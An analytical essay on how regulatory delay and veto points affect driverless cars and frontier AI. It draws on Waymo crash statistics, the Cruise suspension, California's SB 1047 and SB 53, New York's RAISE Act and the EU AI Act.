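Driverless cars are a better test of the harm done by delay than reactors or drugs, because they run on AI and crash records show both the harm they cause and the harm they prevent. If a driverless car crashes less often than human drivers on the same streets, anyone can estimate how many injuries would result from a year's delay.

### RAND's forecast

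In 2017 American regulators were debating how safe driverless cars should be before the public could use them. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple tool for thinking about this question. The user enters assumptions about how safe the cars are at first, how quickly they improve and spread, and how much people drive. The model then estimates annual road deaths with and without driverless cars.

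The pair examined 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), from the nonprofit research institute where they worked, compares two of them:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
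| Time to reach 80% of all miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. An early launch also saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, but that result is largely built into the model. If the cars are always safer than human drivers, and launching early makes nobody less willing to use them, more driverless miles will mean fewer deaths unless people start driving much more. The size of the difference in deaths is more informative, but it depends on the user's guesses, and Kalra and Groves say that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

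The two scenarios also leave out public anger. Kalra, whose spouse was running a driverless-vehicle company at the time, warned that a backlash against a single crash could halt the industry. She thought the right safety threshold for launch was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. Suppose a backlash would keep the cars off the road until 2070, and only an early launch risked one. On RAND's figures, launching early would save more lives on average as long as the chance of a backlash was below about 47 percent.

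Neither scenario resembles what happened. Driverless cars arrived in 2020 as taxis in Phoenix, run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They have spread slowly. Waymo reported in an earlier update that its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, which is about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive.

Most of the delay so far probably came from engineering and cost, so critics cannot blame it on precaution. Arizona's regulators have required little more than paperwork since 2018, yet Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix were only 74,000 in 2020 and did not reach 20.9 million until 2024, according to company figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The cars also turned out to be much more than 10 percent safer than human drivers, so regulators never really faced the choice that RAND modelled.

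### What the crash records show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance. It takes the human rate from police reports and traffic data for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, it also raises the human rate to allow for crashes that people never report.

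| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone could not plausibly explain a drop from 58. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between about 85 and 99 percent.

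The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data. In an outside check, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

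Estimates of how much safer driverless cars are depend a good deal on the benchmark for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains part of the gap, and its focus on busy neighbourhoods probably explains much of the rest. The cars have about 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on Waymo's numbers and 76 percent fewer on those of Teoh and colleagues.

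Both analyses cover fairly easy driving, with no freeways and hardly any snow. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful, sober driver. The results apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

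Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the national average, human drivers would cause three or four deaths over the distance its cars have covered, so one or two unusual crashes could change the result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), for example, reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count that ignores fault would include his death.

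### The price of a year

A rough estimate of the lives lost to delay needs four numbers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives two of them: Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and in 2022 there were 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. The estimate also assumes that driverless cars take over an extra 1 percent of all miles each year and reduce deaths per mile by 80 percent, roughly what Waymo has achieved for injury crashes.

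A one-year delay would then leave people driving an extra 32 billion miles in every later year while the cars were still spreading. The annual cost is

32 billion × (1.34 ÷ 100 million) × 0.8 ≈ 340 deaths,

or about 6,900 deaths over 20 years. If the cars only halved the death rate, the total would be about 4,300. If they spread twice as fast, it would double. The national death rate has fallen somewhat since 2022, which lowers all of these figures.

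Stopping today's service would do far less harm. At 4 million miles a week, a year without Waymo would mean about two extra deaths. It would also mean around 45 more crashes with serious injuries, based on Waymo's estimate that it was preventing one every eight days. Almost all the harm from a veto therefore comes from the growth it postpones. While the company has few cars, those that one city refuses may go to another, so the country loses little. A national ban, or enough local ones to discourage investment, would do much more harm.

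Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could also add traffic. With deaths per mile down 80 percent, total deaths would still fall as long as fewer than five driverless miles replaced each mile of human driving. But a passenger who would otherwise have taken a train would be no safer in a robotaxi.

### Who can stop a robotaxi

The federal government has little say over driverless cars before they reach the road. Its vehicle safety standards do not address automated driving, as Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) explain, so a company can put its software in an ordinary car without federal approval. A car with no steering wheel may need an exemption, which federal law has long limited to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Otherwise the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts after something goes wrong, mainly through recalls.

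States have the stronger veto. In California, a company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars and another from the utilities commission to charge passengers. Cities there can object to the cars but cannot refuse them. After Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, asked state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether the cars could operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

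In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on safety grounds. Three of its cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later Waymo recalled its whole fleet, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts at 4,488 vehicles. Waymo said nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes another recall over much the same problem, so the regulator had reason to doubt a quick fix. The ban left the rest of the service running and applied only to freeways, for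 which Waymo's published comparison offers no evidence.

Other safety rules do not block deployment. California will fine companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026) in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. A bill in Congress would set national standards for the same problem.

Several of the other vetoes of 2026 had more to do with jobs:

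- **Massachusetts:** The governor dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxi services after a union of 70,000 app drivers objected, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*.
- **Illinois:** A bill for a small trial was stuck in a House committee in mid-November. Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*, reports strong opposition from unions, one of which estimates that each car replaces about four jobs.
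- **Minneapolis:** Four council members proposed that every driverless car carry a licensed driver on at least the minimum wage. Waymo called this a "de facto ban", Rogelberg (2026), in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, reports. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judges that protecting jobs was a bigger motive than safety.
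- **Washington, D.C.:** A revised bill would admit the cars but limit each operator to 200, and would give rideshare drivers the right to organise, as Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes.

These cases support Cochrane's prediction that governments would slow AI to protect somebody's income. They are poor evidence against AI safety advocates, who had little to do with them. Concern for safety and the wish to protect incomes do overlap, however. Minneapolis has long, snowy winters, and Waymo's record provides almost no evidence about driving in snow, so a human monitor for the first winter would be a reasonable precaution. A permanent monitor would remove most of the savings from automation, however good the cars became. Drivers do lose income, but a tax on driverless rides could compensate them without keeping safer cars off the road.

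### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite the city's objections. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver fled, and the woman survived with serious injuries.

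Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and did not mention the dragging. The department later said Cruise staff had shown it only a video that ended when the car first stopped. A law firm that investigated for the company concluded that the staff had tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection, without explaining what it showed, although managers already knew about the dragging.

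On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. It told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement but set no end date for the suspension. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later and then recalled all 950 of its vehicles. In 2024 Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion.

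The regulator had reason to suspend the whole fleet, even though a human driver caused the accident and no state takes every human driver off the road after a hit-and-run. One driver's mistake reveals little about other drivers, whereas every Cruise car ran the same software and could have done the same thing. The regulator also depended on the company to report what its cars did, and could no longer trust those reports.

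Waymo's experience is the best evidence that Cruise was suspended mostly because it had lost regulators' trust. Waymo kept its permits from the same department, in the same city, and within six months the state let it expand its paid service to Los Angeles. A general panic about driverless cars would have stopped both companies. The public lost a competitor, and without Cruise's mileage, nobody can say how many crashes its cars would have prevented. But General Motors chose to leave, and if Cruise had given a frank account at the first meeting, the result might well have been a recall and a shorter suspension.

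### Where gradual release stops working

Driverless cars suit a gradual approach because a bad crash hurts only a few people on one street. A company can start with a few hundred cars in a dry city, compare them with human drivers nearby, and later let them drive on freeways or in snow. If the cars do something dangerous, a state can stop them within a day, or stop them only on the roads where the trouble occurred. The main veto, suspending a permit, is also easy to reverse, because the company still has its cars and engineers when the state restores the permit.

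AI developers can copy some of this with a frontier model they keep on their own servers. They can give a few users access, watch for misuse, and then widen or withdraw that access.

Gradual release fails once a model's weights are public, or if the first serious accident could be very large. Like a drug trial, it is poor at revealing rare harms, and even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. For a model that can do things no person can, regulators would also have no human accident rate to use as a baseline when deciding how much risk is acceptable.

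## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

AI safety advocates helped write the frontier AI bills that reached the governors of California and New York in 2024 and 2025. The texts of those bills are therefore good evidence of whether the advocates want veto points, unlike the rules for reactors, drugs or driverless cars, which they had no part in making.

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means proposing it to a legislator and campaigning for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. Both houses passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

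### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. An analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

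Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send that copy to the state's attorney general. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.

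Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

SB 1047 would have required an independent auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, including the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

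### Who could have stopped a release

Opponents worried most about a clause that barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The clause also barred them from using such a model internally, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance.

SB 1047 did not require an official to approve a model's release. The developer judged the risk itself, and had up to 30 days after release to send the attorney general its first signed statement of compliance. If the attorney general thought the model too dangerous, the state had to sue and persuade a judge to intervene. A violation could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, but only if it had led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public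 safety. For a model whose training used $100 million of computing, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. A court could also award damages.

The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The board would have approved regulations, such as the yearly update of the computing threshold, but would have had no authority over individual models.

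SB 1047 did contain a veto point, because a court could have stopped a release entirely. But this veto was much weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's or the FDA's. A drug maker must satisfy the FDA before it can sell a drug, whereas under SB 1047 a model would have stayed on the market unless the state persuaded a judge to block it.

The draft that the California Legislature was considering in April 2024 was stronger than the final bill. It included a Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would review developers' certifications about the safety of their models. The office was dropped during negotiations. The final text therefore shows what the sponsors would accept, so critics can fairly cite the drafts as better evidence of what the sponsors wanted.

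### Casado's demand for evidence

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was among the bill's most persistent critics. He thought lawmakers should have first identified AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine and ordinary software. Until someone has done that, he argued, nobody can say which rule would reduce the danger or whether existing law already deals with it.

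The bill partly met this demand. It did not count harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer could have used the marginal-risk argument as a defence in court. Casado, however, wanted the evidence before legislators passed a law.

In 2024 that evidence was thin. Advocates often cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students with no scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the students had within an hour identified four potential pandemic pathogens and learned which DNA suppliers might not screen their orders. But no second group tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not measure marginal risk. RAND ran an exercise that did include such a group, and reported in January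 2024 that chatbots made no significant difference to the quality of teams' plans for a biological attack.

This changed within about a year. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. Both companies relied heavily on their own tests in making these decisions.

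One difficulty for Casado's position is that the companies that would bear the cost of regulation also hold much of the evidence about whether it is needed. After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of academics and policy experts to advise on frontier models. The group agreed with Casado that policy should focus on marginal risk, but it cited how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer and recommended that AI developers disclose their risk assessments. A disclosure law is a reasonable answer to Casado because it helps produce the evidence he asks for without blocking anything in the meantime.

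### Open models, start-ups and the hidden veto

The objection about open models was stronger. If someone else fine-tuned a published model for less than $10 million, the bill treated the result as a derivative of the original and required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither version would cause a critical harm. Yet anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in August 2024 that the bill would harm open-source work and academic research by making developers responsible for what others did with their models. She later became one of the three leaders of Newsom's working group.

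Some critics misread the bill. The shutdown rule applied only to copies of a model that the developer controlled. Critics had feared that it would make open models illegal, because nobody can switch off copies on strangers' computers. They also exaggerated the threat to small start-ups. The bill itself set the $100 million floor, which officials could raise with inflation but not lower. The bill would have covered a start-up that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model, but few could afford that.

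The bill's supporters said it mostly made companies keep promises they had already made. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the required safeguards as "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". Supporters added that developers can already be sued for negligence if their carelessness helps cause a disaster.

Opponents replied that liability can work as a hidden veto. Nobody could have assured a developer in advance that its model posed no "unreasonable risk". SB 1047 had no equivalent of drug approval, after which a company at least knows it may sell the drug. A developer would have had only its lawyers' opinion, and cautious lawyers might have advised against release.

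Liability works as intended when a company holds back a model because it would have to pay for the damage, but it can also deter worthwhile releases if the developer would collect little of the benefit. A company that sells access to a model earns something from every useful answer, while one that gives the weights away earns almost nothing from the hospital or university that uses them and could still have been sued under SB 1047 after a disaster. The bill would therefore have discouraged some open releases that were good for the public as a whole, along with some that were too dangerous to make. We can't tell from the bill's text which group was larger.

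### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He did not argue that the bill gave officials too much power to say no. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

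Taken literally, much of this is a case for regulating more models. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto for a simpler reason, saying the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber 2024). Newsom's later conduct suggests that such concerns mattered more to him than the threshold. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and an even narrower focus on large companies, but without the ban on risky releases.

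### What survived in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

That law was Wiener's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also sponsored this bill, this time with the Secure AI Project. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months or so, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its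 models internally.

The law does not specify what a company's framework must promise, and Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither state requires any particular test. But a company has to obey its own framework. If the framework promises to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing it earlier breaks the law. In effect, each developer sets the conditions that can veto its own releases, and it can change them as long as it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days.

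New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier Senate draft had also required yearly independent audits.

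Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to replace most of it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8828* (2026), copies much of SB 53 almost word for word. Hochul signed it in March 2026.

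| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | The same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No |
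| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training compute | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order to stop a violation | Yes | No, except in whistleblower cases | No |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

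SB 53 also lost provisions on its way through the legislature. The Assembly committee's list of cuts includes independent audits from 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million, whistleblower protection for contractors, and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. A state department will now only advise the legislature each year on the law's definitions. The loss of the attorney general's power matters because, as the committee noted, dangerous models may need less computing power as training becomes more efficient, and a fixed threshold would then miss them.

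Another cut means that, under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If thieves copied a company's most dangerous model, the company would have no duty under either law to report it until somebody was hurt, when a warning would be much less useful.

New York's amendment also added a requirement that resembles a licence, which SB 53 does not have. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement about its owners and contacts and paying a share of the programme's costs. But the state's financial regulator, which runs the programme, has no power to reject a developer because its model is unsafe, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. For a company just above the revenue threshold, a year of penalties would be less than 0.1% of its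 revenue. The regulator may add reporting requirements without new legislation, so critics who expect rules to grow have some reason to watch it.

Neither law lets opponents sue over the quality of a disclosure, the feature that made environmental review so slow. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, and the RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations. The text of New York's amendment provides only for fines, although Gluck's comparison also lists court orders among the state's remedies. SB 53 also removes some potential veto points. California has more than 500 cities and counties, and the law overrides any rule they have adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

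The lobbying gives mixed support to the claim that incumbents capture such rules. Anthropic backed SB 53, but OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, and several business groups that represent large technology companies resisted both bills. One of the groups' objections was that SB 53 left out small developers, which might also build dangerous models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. This was a fair point about safety, but accepting it would have imposed on newcomers the compliance costs that critics say protect incumbents.

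### The first year of SB 53

There is little evidence so far about how SB 53 works in practice. California's first official summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, and New York's is due a year later. The summaries may be short because the laws define an incident narrowly.

The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that it had followed the framework, because the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own for long periods. The model was already on sale when the argument began, and SB 53 gave no one the power to take it off the market. The attorney general could seek at most $1 million per violation.

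Anthropic told the legislature in 2025 that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. If so, the law requires little new of them beyond paperwork. Business groups objected mainly to the paperwork, citing a possible $1 million fine for a clerical error and a 15-day deadline that might pass before a company had all the facts. The law contains no stage at which an official could hold up a model, so the groups did not point to one. Developers kept releasing frontier models throughout 2026.

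A law that mostly requires what companies already do will not prevent much harm. Anthropic argued that competition might tempt developers to cut back on testing and disclosure, and that a legal minimum would stop them. That is plausible but will be hard to check, because nobody can observe what the companies would have disclosed without the law.

### Fifty legislatures

Opponents of state AI laws often make a different version of the charge, arguing that even if each law is mild, fifty legislatures add up to fifty veto points. Whether they do depends on what the laws contain. If every state could block a model, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the model would get past all fifty only about 8 percent of the time. States tend to copy one another, so the real odds would be better, but a company that wanted to serve the whole country would still have to satisfy the strictest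 state. Fifty disclosure laws, by contrast, could mean fifty times the paperwork, but none could stop a release.

So far the two main frontier laws are close enough that one set of documents should largely satisfy both. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats this alignment as the purpose of the amendments. A developer that works in both states can meet New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents everywhere. Both laws let state officials accept a federal reporting system in place of their own, if Congress or a federal agency creates one that is at least as strict. Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, one of the federal bills of late 2026, borrows most of SB 53's definition of an incident but would count a theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt.

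Most of the patchwork of state AI laws has little to do with AI safety, meaning the prevention of catastrophes. In October 2026, for example, Pennsylvania banned advertisements that use AI-generated content to mislead buyers about a product, according to Sidley's *AI Monitor* (2026). Supporters of permissionless innovation say they prefer this kind of law, which targets a specific abuse. Colorado's 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending was much broader, and the state postponed it before it took effect. Civil rights concerns inspired that law much more than fear of losing control of AI did.

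Opponents of state AI laws have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, partly because it offered no federal rules in place of the state ones.

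President Trump then acted on his own, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", to avoid having "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

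In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, while letting them keep general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection. Congress had not done so by early December, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

A single national standard is a sensible goal, because a model's risks cross state lines and a federal agency could hire experts that most states cannot. It would also satisfy Fukuyama's wish for a government that can reach a decision. Overriding the state laws without replacing them would be harder to defend, because it would remove two laws that block nothing, and the information they provide, to prevent stricter laws that no state has yet enacted.

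### Whether Americans would accept slower AI

Polls suggest that most Americans would trade some speed for safety. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with America's technological rivalry with China, asked people to choose between two positions. Eighty percent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 percent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer such rules. In a Pew Research Center survey published that April, 58 percent of adults worried more that government regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 21 percent that it would go too far.

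The Gallup question did not specify how long the delay would be or what respondents might lose by it. Many people who would accept a few months' wait for a better chatbot might object to a few years' wait for a cancer drug. The question also combined AI safety with data security, which is popular in its own right. The answers are good evidence of support for rules like SB 53, but much weaker evidence of support for a veto.

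In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which had called for the 2023 pause, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This is roughly the strong version of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The institute has an interest in the result, and few respondents are likely to have thought much about what such a proof would involve.

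Both sides polled voters on SB 1047, and each got the answers it wanted. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described the bill's safety requirements and found large majorities in support. The California Chamber of Commerce told voters that the bill would create a state agency to determine how companies could develop AI, that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying bureaucrats, and that companies might leave the state. Of those voters, 28 percent supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. The final bill gave its new board no power over how companies built models, and its $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly every small start-up.

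## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and is the broadest attempt by any democracy to regulate AI in advance. It covers frontier models as well as software that ranks job applicants or guides surgical robots. Critics often cite it as an example of what AI safety advocates would do elsewhere. Most of the veto points it creates are in parts of the law that have little to do with preventing catastrophes.

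### Bans, high-risk uses and general-purpose models

The Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping the internet for photographs to build face-recognition databases, and reading employees' emotions at work. The newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

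High-risk systems are legal, but a developer must meet a long list of requirements before selling one. Some of these systems are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Others are for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The developer has to manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system. The system must then pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements.

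Separate duties apply to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Most developers must document how they built the model and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk". *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, defines this as a risk that is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that could spread widely through products built on them. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce any systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

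### Who can refuse permission

| What the Act covers | Who must agree in advance |
|---|---|
| Police use of live face recognition in public places | A judge or independent authority, for each use |
| High-risk biometric systems | The developer alone if it follows official standards, otherwise an outside body |
| Software for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and other listed uses | The developer alone |
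| AI safety components in products such as medical devices | Often an outside body, under existing product law |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer alone |

The Act's strictest permission rule applies to governments. Police need an authority's approval before they use live face recognition. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must ask within 24 hours and delete the results if the authority refuses. The authority has a full veto, but the rule protects citizens from the state and does not keep any product off the market.

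For companies, the veto points are the notified bodies, mostly private testing firms that governments have authorised to certify products. If a system needs a certificate, a company cannot legally sell it until a notified body grants one. This resembles drug approval, except that the company can usually choose which notified body to apply to. Competition among these bodies may shorten the wait, but it may also reward lenient ones.

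Most of the listed uses don't require assessment by a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a company that makes hiring or credit-scoring software assesses its own product. The company must complete extensive paperwork, and officials can later order the product off the market, but nobody has to approve it before it is sold. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or national governments object. Outside assessors could therefore gain a veto over these products without new legislation.

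Missing standards can also create the kind of veto the critics describe, without anyone intending it. A company that makes biometric systems may assess itself only if it follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or an official substitute. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). National governments were also late in setting up the assessment system. If the high-risk rules had started in August 2026 as planned, some companies might have needed a certificate that hardly anyone was ready to issue.

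No official has to approve a frontier model before its release. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, can evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission may then "request" that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (European Commission, *Article 93*). A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. This is a stronger power than California's vetoed bill would have created, because the Commission can act first and leave the company to go to court. Curiously, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to ask for safeguards against a systemic risk, but may ask for a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate", which is a lower bar.

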